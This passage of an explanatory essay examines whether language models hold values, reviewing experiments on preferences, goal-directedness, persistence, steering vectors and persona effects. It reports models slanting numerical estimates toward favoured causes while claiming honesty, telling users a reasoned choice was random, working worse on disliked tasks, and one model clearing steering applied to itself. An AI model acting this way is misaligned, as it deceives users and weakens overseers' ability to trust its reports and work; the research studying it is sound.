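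Nahum and colleagues also added short messages to the same tasks. A promise of $1,000 made models more likely to choose a task, but such encouragement improved their work only in some cases. Messages that called a task pointless reliably made the work worse. One of these messages was that there was no point in trying hard, which is close to an instruction not to try hard.

### Do the studies contradict each other?

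The studies gave preferences quite different opportunities to act:

| Study and measure | What changed between trials | What the model could do | Did preferences matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Ackerman, writing | The outcome of winning | Write better | No reliable effect |
| Betley and colleagues, estimates | Which side of the threshold helps the good cause | Give another number | Yes, strongly in some models |
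| Slama and colleagues, advice | The entities on offer | Recommend one | Yes, in all five models |
| Slama and colleagues, quiz | Who gets the prize money | Answer more accurately | Slightly, and not always in the expected direction |
| Nahum and colleagues, finished work | The task itself | Do better work | Perhaps, but ability may explain it |

Preferences seem to affect what a model says much more readily than how well it works. Differences between models can't explain all of this, because Kimi K2.5 took part in both Zhou and Ackerman's contest and Betley and colleagues' bet, and only its estimates responded to what was at stake. But the two studies also concerned different preferences. A model might care whether money goes to a good cause, while its ranking of nationalities affects only its answers when someone forces it to choose.

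The two studies come closest to conflicting on effort, which both measured. In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues asked models to send bitcoin to various recipients with a tool that always failed, and counted the attempts. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tried more often for recipients they liked more, with correlations of 0.62, 0.50 and 0.42. A preference did seem to affect how hard a model tried. The researchers removed outright refusals, but a model that is uneasy about a recipient may also be quick to accept an error message as a reason to stop.

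If so, dislike would reduce effort more reliably than liking increases it, which fits Zhou and Ackerman's results. In their contest, harmful outcomes made the writing worse. High-ranked outcomes had a clear advantage only at the largest differences in utility, and only policies contributed to it. The models seem to have created that advantage by writing poorly for policies they ranked low, since their writing for high-ranked policies was no better than for unspecified outcomes.

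*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) gives another reason not to generalise from one kind of choice. In standard one-off decisions, models gave considerable weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment, but the weights inferred from their play in strategic games were lower. The strength of a preference can therefore differ even between two kinds of choice.

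These studies measured only behaviour, so they don't show whether a single internal state produces the different effects. To test that, researchers could steer the model along one direction, such as Gemma's preference vector, and see whether its choices, estimates and writing all shift towards the same end.

### Separating a value from its usual companion

A preference that shows up in several kinds of behaviour may still depend on a surface feature that usually accompanies the valued outcome. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain the options, all of whom happen to practise family medicine. An assistant that had noticed only the specialty would recommend family doctors even if they didn't explain the options.

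Their method first ties a value to a surface feature and then separates them. A model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices that a user has made between two AI tools. The user might always have chosen a tool that avoids harm and speaks formally over one that promotes justice and speaks informally. The model then has to predict the user's choice between a harm-avoiding tool that speaks informally and a justice-promoting tool that speaks formally. The score is the share of predictions that follow the value:

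Score = predictions that follow the value / all predictions

Random guessing would score 0.5. The nine models averaged 0.30, so they followed the surface feature 70% of the time. Telling them to go by the underlying value raised their scores, but the scores stayed below chance. The user's earlier choices fit both predictions equally well, so neither is a mistake. The result shows which explanation the models tend to use in such cases.

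The benchmark tests what a model infers about a user's values, not what the model values. A good salesperson can tell what customers care about without sharing their concerns, and someone with firm principles may misread other people. But the method would also work on a model's own choices. Researchers could train a model on choices in which the honest answer is always the formal one, then have it choose between an honest informal answer and a misleading formal one. To test flexibility too, they could give it a new task, such as correcting a misleading chart. Betley and colleagues' reversed bet already uses this method of separation, because it distinguishes helping the good cause from giving a high number.

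### Honesty as a limit on means

Honesty and promise-keeping are a problem for the flexibility condition. A person who wants to get to an appointment may take a train, a taxi or a bicycle, but an honest person doesn't look for every way to increase honesty in the world. If one lie would stop five colleagues from lying, a state that led to whatever reduced lying would favour telling that lie, but many people would say that honesty rules it out. Similarly, someone who values keeping promises doesn't make extra promises just to have more to keep.

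Moral constraints restrict the means a person may use to pursue other ends. If every value has to involve using means to achieve an end of its own, these constraints are not values. That is hard to accept, especially since the working sense of "value" includes favouring some ways of acting.

A defender of the condition can reply that constraints have a flexibility of their own, which shows in recognising violations in new forms. An honest person avoids false statements, but also avoids a true statement chosen to mislead, a chart with a distorted scale, or a coin toss repeated until it comes out right. A trained reflex against false sentences would catch only the first of these. The condition could then cover both kinds of value:

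- **For an end:** the state favours an action to the extent that the agent expects it to bring the end about.
- **For a constraint:** the state counts against an action that the agent recognises as a violation, whatever end the action would serve.

In both cases, the agent responds to what an action amounts to rather than to its surface form, so a fixed response fails.

By this standard, the honesty in Claude's giraffe estimates looks narrow. The model kept saying that it would give its honest estimate while it adjusted the number of spots until the good cause won. It may have no real commitment to honesty, or its commitment may rule out false statements but not slanted estimates. Betley and colleagues also consider that models may mean to be unbiased but be unable to detect their own bias. That could explain why Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias in choosing leisure activities when they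 reasoned for as long as possible. But it fits other cases badly, because some models decided on their favourite activity in their reasoning and then told the user that the choice was random.

Betley and colleagues' grading experiment tests more directly whether a model can recognise a new kind of violation. Two coding agents had to pick the best answers from a file that labelled each answer with the name of the model that had supposedly written it. The labels influenced both agents' choices. The researchers then told the agents to load only the columns appropriate for a fair assessment, without saying which columns those were. Claude Code stopped favouring particular labels, but Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, remained biased until the researchers named the columns to load. So Claude Code could work out what would be unfair in this file, but it avoided the unfairness only when asked to.

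Recognising violations can't be enough, because a skilled liar also knows the ways to mislead people. The constraint has to keep the agent from committing them. Models' responses to Zhou and Ackerman's harmful outcomes may be an example, since some models refused to write and those that did write produced worse work. Both responses make the harmful outcome less likely, which fits a constraint against contributing to harm. But the writing might have been worse because the prompt contained disturbing text. A useful control would be a prompt that describes the same bioweapons programme but has the sponsor pay to shut it down. A model that was avoiding harm should then write as well as it can.

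## Does a value have to persist?

An agent can be flexible about means and still fail to persist in either of two senses. It can give up at the first setback, or it can lose interest in its goal by the next day. A climber who tries the same peak three times in a week and then never climbs again continues after setbacks but doesn't keep her goal for long. Someone who has played chess all his life but resigns whenever he loses a piece keeps his goal but gives up at setbacks.

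### Torpedoes, thermostats and a ball in a bowl

Continuing after setbacks was central to mid-century attempts to explain goals through behaviour. Philosophers such as Gerd Sommerhoff, Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel wanted to say what a homing missile has in common with a hunting falcon, without appealing to anyone's intentions. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, summarises their approach in two conditions:

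- **Plasticity:** the system reaches the outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths.
- **Persistence:** if something disturbs the system, within a certain range, the system compensates and stays on course for the outcome.

Plasticity includes reaching the same place by different means, but it also includes reaching it from a new starting point by the same method. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) illustrates persistence with a homing torpedo that follows the sounds of passing whales for a while and then turns back towards its target ship.

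A ball in a bowl seems to meet both conditions, since it rolls to the bottom from any side and returns there after a nudge. Nagel excluded it because it has no internal parts that respond to one another, as the torpedo's do. A thermostat does have such parts, since its sensor switches on the heating when the room cools. These philosophers were content to call a thermostat goal-directed, but hardly anyone would say that it values 20°C. It is therefore a counterexample to the idea that persistence is enough for a value, though not to their theory of goals.

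The theory also has trouble with goals that the system never reaches. Tugby discusses Israel Scheffler's example of a cat that crouches by a mousehole when no mouse comes out. Its behaviour fits waiting for a mouse, but also waiting for a bird. Tugby argues that the simplest definitions based on the obvious reply, that the cat would have chased a mouse if one had appeared, either face counterexamples or become empty.

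### Scoring a mouse

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better we can predict an agent's choices by assuming that the agent pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random.

Let U(d, s) be how well action d serves the goal in situation s. An agent that pursues the goal with reliability β takes action d with this probability:

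P(d | s) = exp(β × U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β × U(d′, s))

The sum runs over all available actions d′. When β is 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more and more consistently. Among all agents that achieve a given level of success, this one is the most random, so the prediction assumes nothing about the agent beyond its goal and its level of success. For a single decision between n actions, the score is:

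MEG = highest average, over all β, of [ln P(d | s) − ln(1/n)]

The average is over the situations the real agent meets and the actions it takes in them. In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse smells cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and runs one way. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. A random guess has a log probability of ln(1/2), or about −0.69.

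- **Perfect mouse:** it always runs towards the cheese. A very large β predicts every move with certainty, so the score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69.
- **Mixed mouse:** it runs towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best β gives that move a probability of 0.8, for an average log probability of −0.50 and a score of 0.19.
- **Random mouse:** no β predicts better than guessing, so the score is 0.

A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the cheese's position would predict its moves equally well.

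Now consider a mouse with a fixed reflex to run left, whatever it smells. The same formula gives these scores:

| Mouse | Cheese always on the left | Cheese on the left 80% of the time | Cheese on the left half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always runs left | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Runs at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A reflex that happens to reach the goal in every tested case gets a perfect score, and moving the cheese lowers that score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG applies only to the situations in which the researcher measures it. They suggest that changing the situation might distinguish true goals from ones that only happen to fit the behavior.

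Moving the cheese is a limited test, though. The mouse that always runs left would still score 0.69 for the goal of being on the left. If the choice of goals is wide enough, any fixed rule is perfectly directed at producing its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in scoring a language model against the text it writes. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Moving the cheese also doesn't expose a habit of turning towards the smell, because that habit scores 0.69 wherever the cheese is. The experimenter would have to spoil the cheese to detect it.

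### Rebuilding a fallen tower

Tests of language models have looked for persistence more directly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, gave eight models tasks with simulated blocks in March and April 2025. All eight are now old, the newest being Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their main measure compares how well a model does with how well it could do:

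Goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

The researchers estimated the model's abilities from separate, simpler tasks. If random choices gave towers of 15 cm and full use of its abilities would give 17 cm, a model that built towers of 16 cm would score 0.5.

Two more tasks concern persistence. In one, the model builds a tower of 15 blocks. The tower falls when it reaches a certain height, and the model can rebuild it or give up. In the other, the model estimates a block's height with an instrument whose typical error is 10% of the height, and it can measure as often as it likes. For an 8 cm block, the typical error is 0.8 cm after one measurement, 0.4 cm after averaging four and 0.2 cm after averaging sixteen, so each halving of the error takes more measurements than the last.

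The models ranked in much the same order on both tasks as on the main measure, except for some Gemini models. Every model took fewer measurements when it estimated heights as only one step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, said it should probably take several measurements, and then continued without taking more.

Everitt and colleagues admit that the number of measurements can be a misleading sign of persistence. Language models sometimes get stuck repeating the same output, and a model stuck on the command to measure would look extremely persistent. They say the test therefore can't distinguish habitual from deliberate behaviour. Weaker models did sometimes get stuck, so Everitt and colleagues compared medians, which a few very long runs hardly affect.

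One way to tell the two apart would be to state in the prompt that the instrument is exact. A model that wanted an accurate height would then measure once, while a model stuck in a loop would keep measuring. Even a model that measured once might be persistent only in following instructions.

### Drawn to a key but still on course

The maze study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, included a test much like moving the cheese. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B moved one step at a time through mazes written as text. The researchers reflected, rotated or transposed each maze, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to performance, so a fixed tendency to go left or up is unlikely to explain the model's success.

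The useless key did affect the model. In mazes without a door, the model collected the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. But only about 3% of its moves were wrong, and it reached the goal in 98.9% of runs. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a key, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. The model could still have a goal despite this sensitivity to an irrelevant cue, just as the torpedo could still be pursuing the ship despite the whales.

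The study also examined the network's internal activity, which could help with failures like the cat's, where behaviour alone leaves the goal unclear. A probe reconstructed the model's map of the maze from this activity, with about 70% of the cells correct. On average, the map placed the model and the goal within two steps of their true positions. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, about 58% would have been right if this map had been accurate. Those failures may therefore come from a mistaken map rather than a lack of interest in the goal. But the 58% figure needs a baseline, because a maze often has more than one good move, and some wrong moves would look right on any inaccurate map.

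Another probe decoded the model's plans from its internal activity. It predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time from activity recorded after the model had reasoned, compared with 25% for guessing. It predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time from activity recorded before the reasoning, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. But when the researchers patched activity to move the goal or the model's position, the model's choices changed only if they patched every layer at once. The probes show that the network carries information about its goal, but it remains uncertain what role that information plays in causing the model's choices.

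### The same value with and without a prompt

A maze run is too short to show whether a model keeps the same goals across contexts. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compares "intrinsic" values, which models express unprompted, with values they are prompted to hold. It uses ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including benevolence, achievement and security.

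They collected answers to real users' questions under both conditions, and another model sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. For each condition, Han and colleagues subtracted the average activity for answers that didn't express the value from the average for those that did. This gave an intrinsic and a prompted direction for each value. The two pointed partly the same way in every layer. To find what was distinctive about each, Han and colleagues removed the part that lay along the other. They then steered Qwen2.5-7B with the results and measured how much more strongly it expressed each value:

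| Direction used for steering | Average rise on a 6-point questionnaire | Average rise in free answers, scored 0–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 1.74 | 0.98 |
| Prompted | 2.21 | 1.04 |
| Intrinsic, overlap removed | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | 1.62 | 0.52 |

In free answers, removing the overlap reduced the effect of both directions by about half. On the questionnaire, the prompted direction kept most of its effect. Han and colleagues attribute this to a general mechanism for following instructions, because the difference between the prompted and intrinsic directions was similar for all ten values. Steering along that difference also made models more likely to follow instructions in unrelated tasks, such as translating with a specified grammatical gender. The part found only in the intrinsic direction led to more varied wording.

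So something carries over between a value that a model expresses unprompted and one it has just been given in a prompt. But this may be only the theme of the value, because the directions come from answers that another model classified by what they express. A novelist can write about ambition in many voices without being ambitious. To show that a value persists, researchers would need to find the same state affecting the model's choices about outcomes across contexts, as well as its self-descriptions and advice.

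### A direction that changes sides

A direction can also stop matching the label that researchers gave it. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma-3-27B's activity at the answer "Yes" or "No" to separate true answers from false ones. For each question, φ⁺ is the probe's score for the true answer and φ⁻ its score for the false one:

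Margin = sum of (φ⁺ − φ⁻) over all questions

The margin was clearly positive with no earlier conversation. It turned negative after a prompt that introduced "opposite day", a game of giving the opposite of the real answer, with two examples. A probe for ethical answers reversed in the same way.

These first probes may have tracked whichever answer was expected of the model. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new factual probe on ordinary and opposite-day prompts together. It still reversed on some questions in longer conversations. For one of these conversations, the researchers replayed a script as if Gemma had taken part in it. In the script, the model talks about the power of chakras, the energy centres of some spiritual traditions, and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin for questions about chakras turned negative, while the margin for general science stayed roughly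 the same.

In a scripted debate between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side in turn. Science fiction stories had much less effect than conversations in which the model played a part. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the changes reflect the role the model is playing more than a change in what it believes.

The study examined facts and, in one simple test, ethics, but not preferences, and it covered only a few conversations. It didn't establish that the directions it probed cause the model's answers, though in separate steering experiments the same intervention could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. Still, the study gives researchers reason to recheck any direction they have labelled as a value. If the direction reverses, the model's evaluation may have changed, or the direction may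 always have meant something like "what this character would say".

### Does the value belong to the persona?

Gemma's preference vector came to favour harmful answers when the model played a cruel character, which raises the same problem for values. One response is that the model had no value, because a value is a standing state and its preference depended on a sentence in the prompt. Another is that each persona has its own values.

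An actor who plays Iago doesn't want to ruin Othello, and the audience can confirm this by talking to him after the show. A language model has no obvious equivalent of the actor offstage, because its default assistant is also a persona. The comparison with acting therefore doesn't show that the assistant's values are real and those of a cruel character it plays are pretence.

Suppose a travel agency runs the same model under two prompts, one for a budget planner and one for a luxury concierge. The planner looks for savings on flights, hotels and insurance in every conversation. Saying that the planner values low prices therefore predicts much of what it does, even though the concierge ignores prices. If both warn customers about a noisy hotel when keeping quiet would earn a commission, honesty may be a value of the model as a whole.

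A value that changes with the persona can still be a value of that persona, if it is stable while the model plays the part and returns when the model resumes it. But it would be wrong to call it a value of the model without naming the persona. The difference matters to people who rely on the model, because a new prompt can replace a persona, such as a planner concerned about prices, along with its values.

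### Stubborn habits and changes of heart

Habits are often more persistent than values. The overtrained rat keeps pressing the lever for spoiled food, and a model that puts every answer into bullet points may do so under any persona. People revise their values. Someone may give up meat after visiting a slaughterhouse, or care less about a career after having a child, and we don't usually conclude that they never held the earlier value.

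Requiring that values never change would therefore exclude many real values and admit many habits. A more reasonable requirement is that a value not change in response to irrelevant things. Someone's view on eating meat might reasonably change after they learn what happens in a slaughterhouse, but it shouldn't depend on the order of dishes on a menu. A replayed script in which the model calls itself a god gives it no evidence about chakras, so if a value concerning chakras reversed after such a script, that would count against the value belonging to the model as a whole.

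If a value must already be flexible across means, also requiring it to persist after a setback adds little. When a booking site rejects a payment and the assistant knows another site that sells the ticket, flexibility already requires it to try the other site. Persistence would add only retrying the same site or working harder when there is no better option. How long an agent does this depends on how strong the value is compared with the trouble involved, so someone who walks away from a broken coffee machine still wanted coffee, but only weakly.

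An end that a model pursues flexibly must also persist across contexts to count as a value. An assistant told to find the cheapest flight might try every means it knows, then show no concern for price in the next conversation. It was flexible in how it searched, but it was carrying out an instruction. Its concern for price would be a value only if it outlasted the task and guided choices when nobody had asked it to save money.

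## Does a value have to be integrated with beliefs and other attitudes?

A standing concern for price leads to the choice of a particular flight only in combination with beliefs about what each flight costs, and it usually competes with other concerns, such as comfort and punctuality. A state is integrated to the extent that it combines with beliefs, other values and plans to produce choices. The weakest integration requirement for values is that they be connected to beliefs in the right way. Stricter versions also require stable trade-offs with other values, or that the agent endorse the state that moves it to act.

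### Acting on what one believes

On the functional-role view, a state is a desire because of what it does in combination with other states. Robert Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984) defines desire and belief in terms of each other, in a passage that Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) quote in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true.

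The booking assistant shows what this adds. Its concern for the user's budget gave Flight A a pull of −1.2, because A cost €240 and B cost €170. Suppose the assistant now learns that B charges another €90 for the user's suitcase. B then costs €260, which makes A €20 cheaper. If the pull is proportional to the price difference, it changes to about +0.34, in favour of A. The cached rule "pick direct flights" still contributes +1.5 to A, because the suitcase charge doesn't affect whether a flight is direct.

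The rule does depend on some beliefs. If the assistant learns that A has a stop too, the rule no longer favours A. But the rule responds only to beliefs about its own trigger, whereas a concern for the budget responds to any belief about what an option will cost, including beliefs about suitcases, exchange rates or refunds. The stricter causal test described earlier requires an effect to keep its sign across contexts, so it would count the change from −1.2 to +0.34 against the budget concern, even though a concern for the budget should produce such a change.

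Any state that is flexible across means already has this much integration, because the agent must draw on beliefs about what each new action would achieve. But the view that a desire is whatever disposes an agent to bring something about is still too broad. A nervous tennis player who believes she is about to serve a fault may serve one because of that belief, though she doesn't want to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire describes a variant that excludes such cases by requiring a desire to have the function of producing the action, since her belief doesn't have the function of making her miss.

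This problem is harder to dismiss for language models, whose training begins with predicting text. A state that predicts that the assistant will recommend the train may also cause it to do so, and it is unclear whether the state's function is to predict the recommendation or to produce it. Cancelling the train would help to distinguish a desire from a prediction. A desire to get the traveller to the appointment should lead the assistant to look for a coach, but a mere prediction about the train gives it no reason to.

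Sinhababu (2005), in *What desire is*, adds a link to feeling. To desire something, an agent must act on its beliefs about how to get it, and its beliefs about the outcome must also affect its pleasure or displeasure, for example by causing some pleasure when the outcome seems more likely. This requirement would exclude the cached rule, but it would also exclude every value in a system that feels nothing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, resist such a requirement because one can conceive of an agent that acts out of duty and takes no pleasure in it.

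### What else could a desire need?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply several theories of desire to language agents, programs that combine a language model with written records of observations, goals and plans. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. One resident's starting description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. This agent invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do there, and added their answers to its plan.

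The party planner satisfies Stalnaker's definition quite well. It also satisfies Jerry Fodor's more demanding theory, which requires three things of beliefs and desires:

- They have content, so that a belief can be true and a desire can be fulfilled.
- They have causal powers.
- They mostly follow the generalisations of everyday psychology, such as that people do what they think will get them what they want.

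A written rule to pick direct flights would meet the first two requirements but not the third, because it doesn't combine with beliefs about what a direct flight would achieve. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that language agents have beliefs and desires according to a wide range of theories, though perhaps not those that require pleasure or a humanlike cognitive organisation.

The example is less helpful for finding values inside a network, because the designers wrote the party goal as a sentence in a file. Patrick Butlin raises a more basic doubt in *The Agency in Language Agents*. According to the paper's abstract on PhilPeople, it isn't obvious that these systems are agents at all, since they choose what to do by querying a language model.

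Goldstein and Levinstein look at the model's internal states instead. They collect five conditions for such a state to represent the world: it must carry information, affect behaviour, take part in recognisable reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what it represents, and have acquired its information through a selection process such as training. They argue that language models meet all five. But affecting behaviour is only one condition for being a representation, and even a state that meets all five need not be a desire. The belief that Flight A is delayed, for example, could meet them all.

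For desires, Goldstein and Levinstein also require robust dispositions to act, but they find the evidence for these inconclusive. Coding agents can break a goal into parts, test their work and revise a failed plan. However, users supply the goals, many agents start each session with no memory of the last, and small changes to a prompt can change what a model does. They suggest two replies to the problem of prompt sensitivity. Each session might create a separate agent, so that the one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry. Alternatively, one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the different behaviour. If the first reply is right, a model's values don't persist across sessions, and if the second is right, most of its apparent values are means of pleasing people.

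A holistic account lists more features but doesn't require all of them. Timothy Schroeder describes desire as typically involving several tendencies. Someone who wants tea tends to make some, enjoys the thought of it, keeps thinking about it and considers it a good idea. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever use a list of this kind in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), which defends the view that language models have minds. Goldstein and Levinstein summarise their argument as starting from abilities such as answering questions and making suggestions. But the items on a long list may not be independent in a language model, because a model that has learned how people talk when they want tea can produce several of the signs at once.

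Butlin's chapter *Desire in AI* discusses learning because many AI systems learn by reinforcement, and psychologists associate similar learning with human and animal desires. In *Why Hunger is not a Desire* (2017), he distinguishes desires from basic drives. Hunger didn't make the rats press more for a food they had never eaten while hungry, which suggests a reason for the distinction. A researcher who found such a drive inside a network could mistake it for a value, even though it wouldn't influence choices until the system had learned how good particular outcomes are.

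Plans are another kind of attitude. A person can want to be in both Rome and Oslo on Friday, but can't sensibly intend to be in both. Williams discusses this kind of state in *Intention-like Representations in Language Models?* (2026). If models have something like intentions, a concern for the user's budget should shape the plan for the whole trip as well as the next choice between two flights.

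### Trading one value for another

Suppose the booking assistant pays €60 more for a flight that saves an hour, then picks a hotel an hour further from the airport to save €15. Together, these choices cost the user €45 and save no time. If the assistant had valued an hour at €30 in both cases, it would have rejected both options.

Shea, in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (2026), argues that an agent needs some protection against such self-defeating choices. Researchers can attribute goals based on patterns in behaviour only if those patterns are already fairly coherent, but if they attribute goals by finding real states inside the system, nothing guarantees that those states fit together. The causal criterion relies on internal states, so it would count concerns for time and money as two values even if the assistant alternated between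 them at random.

Shea therefore proposes adding mechanisms for coherence to the list of things that make a system an agent. More capable systems need these mechanisms more, because having more ways to pursue each goal also gives them more ways to undermine their other goals. But this condition applies to the agent as a whole, so it doesn't imply that a single concern stops being a value whenever the agent handles it inconsistently.

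A system could make stable trade-offs by using a common currency, an internal scale on which it compares options as different as a meal, a nap and a phone call. To clarify what would count as evidence for such a scale, Williams adopts two distinctions from the philosopher Chandra Sripada. The first is between a scale that only summarises an agent's choices, so that the agent behaves as if it were comparing numbers, and a scale that is part of the mechanism that produces those choices. Fitting utilities to an agent's choices establishes, alone, only the first kind of scale.

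Ren and colleagues (2026) showed models pairs of conversations and asked which had made them happier. A probe on the models' internal activity predicted these answers with 82.9% accuracy, close to the 84.6% achieved by utilities fitted to the answers themselves. Williams treats the probe as weak evidence of a mechanism, because the researchers didn't intervene on the activity it had identified.

The second distinction is about when the system uses the scale. A decision-phase currency represents how much each available option is worth as the system chooses between them. A learning-phase currency registers how good or bad something was when the system encountered it, and updates what the system will do later. In either case, the evidence must show that the system has a shared scale for unlike things and that it uses that scale. A direction that responds to many kinds of success and failure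 is evidence only of the shared scale.

Andy Han, David Chalmers and Pavel Izmailov (2026) found such a direction by rewarding a small Qwen model for reaching gold in a maze and penalising it for reaching mould. Steering along this direction changed the model's confidence and its tendency to interrupt its own reasoning and refuse requests. But they didn't find a separate score for each option, or signs that the model compared such scores. The model might use the direction to compare continuing against trying something else, which Williams considers possible but unproven. Gilg and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence about decisions, since they found scores for individual tasks and controlled Gemma's choices by changing those scores.

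### A preference that outlasts the steering

A learning-phase currency has to affect choices after the good or bad experience is over. Berg and Kaiser (2026) tested something close to this in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*. They took short first-person passages depicting pleasant states, such as relief and serenity, and unpleasant ones, such as dread and frustration. After removing patterns common in neutral text, they used the difference between the two groups' average model activity as a direction for how good or bad a state is.

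A model then "visited" two zones with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each, and wrote a few sentences about every visit. The researchers steered the model only during visits to one zone. They then switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it would like to continue in. Positive steering made it more likely to choose the steered zone, and negative steering made it less likely.

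The text could explain this result, because steering made the descriptions brighter or gloomier and the model could still read them when it chose. In a second design, the model wrote all its descriptions without steering. The researchers then had it process the same text again and steered it only on the passages about one zone. The text was identical in every condition, and the only difference was in the cache, where a language model saves intermediate results for each word it reads and uses them to write the next words.

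For a given cache c, Berg and Kaiser measured the model's preference for the steered zone S over the unsteered zone U like this:

m(c) = ln p(S) − ln p(U)

Hidden effect = m(steered cache) − m(unsteered cache)

A hidden effect of 0.7, for example, means that steering roughly doubled the odds of choosing S, since e^0.7 is about 2. The effect grew with the strength of the steering and was robust in five of the seven models. When the models were asked which zone to avoid, the effect reversed in every model that had shown it. If the trace had only made a zone's name more likely to appear, the effect would have been the same for both questions.

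This is good evidence of integration. The steering leaves something behind that the model can use later, and its effect on the answer depends on what the model is deciding. With the two questions combined, the effect in all seven models was larger than that of any of 24 random directions, though in Qwen3-32B it came entirely from the question about avoiding.

It is less clear that the trace is a value. Berg and Kaiser rewrote the visits so that someone called Maya made them instead of the model. In the three models they tested, steering on Maya's visits changed the model's own choice about as much as steering on its own visits, with ratios of 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99. When both visitors appeared in one conversation, the model's own visits affected its choice somewhat more than Maya's did. But the steering also changed the model's predictions about Sam, who had never been to either zone, at least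 as much as it changed the model's own choice.

A prediction about Sam answers a factual question, and the test from the taxi example was that a changed value should leave factual answers alone. By that test, the trace looks more like a belief that a zone is pleasant than like the model's own liking for it. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the induced state mainly becomes a value of the zone, which affects the choice no matter who is choosing. The trace may also be a stored score like the one for the left lever in the maze. Researchers could test this by telling the model that the zone had since been rebuilt and seeing whether the preference remained.

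The experiment shows that a representation can exist before it has much influence on choices. Berg and Kaiser compared successive training stages of OLMo-2-32B, an open model. The hidden effect was small in the version that had learned only to predict text. It increased most during preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The direction for good and bad hardly changed between stages, so later training seems to have connected an existing representation to choice. But part of the increase might have occurred because a model trained only to predict text is also worse at answering a question about which zone it wants.

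### Acting against one's own values

A woman who has decided to give up smoking lights a cigarette while thinking that she shouldn't. She remembers the health risks and still thinks they matter as much as before. Philosophers call this weakness of will, and it gives an argument against identifying values with whatever drives action. She is acting against her values, which she would not be doing if the state that makes her light the cigarette were her value. That state also can't be her current judgment of what is best, because she thinks it would be best to stop.

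One might reply that the smoker values both her health and the cigarette, and that the second value outweighed the first. This is plausible if she thinks one more cigarette is worth the risk, but not if she thinks it isn't and smokes anyway. Even then, her concern for her health may affect other choices, such as whether she throws away the packet tomorrow. Weakness of will therefore counts against the claim that every cause of choice is a value, but not against the claim that every value causes some choices.

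Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) offers a way to separate the two sides of such a conflict. An unwilling addict wants a drug but also wants not to act on that desire. He endorses his desire to abstain, not his desire for the drug. In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson objected that a desire about desires is still only a desire, so something more is needed to explain why it represents what the person stands for. Watson instead distinguished wanting from valuing. A squash player who has just lost may want to hit his opponent with the racket without seeing any value in doing so.

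Michael Bratman later explained valuing in terms of policies about what to count as a reason. The booking assistant might be somewhat drawn to hotels that pay it commission but have a policy of giving commission no weight. On this account, the policy shows what the assistant values, even if it occasionally chooses a hotel because of the commission. The policy must be closely connected to the assistant's other attitudes because it governs how the assistant deliberates in many situations.

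Language models sometimes show a similar split between judgment and action. In the block experiments, Gemini 1.5 Pro said it should probably take repeated measurements but didn't. This isn't enough to show weakness of will, because the model may only have been repeating a familiar phrase when it said what it should do. Letting a model act on its own internal states would give better evidence of what it endorses.

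Berg and Kaiser tried something like this with OLMo-2-32B. They told the model that they had applied an "adjustment", without saying what it did, and gave it one tool to apply the adjustment and another to clear it. The model could learn what the adjustment did only by watching its own output. It cleared full-strength negative steering in about 35% of rounds and half-strength negative steering in about 21%, compared with 4 to 5% for positive steering and about 7% for random directions. It rarely applied positive steering to itself. In one session it wrote that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences, and cleared the steering in the same turn.

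The model might have been responding to gloomy words in its own output rather than to its hidden state, because this design didn't separate the two. Williams proposes a cleaner version, the painkiller test, in which the model gets three buttons that raise, lower or don't change the state, and chooses again without having written anything in between.

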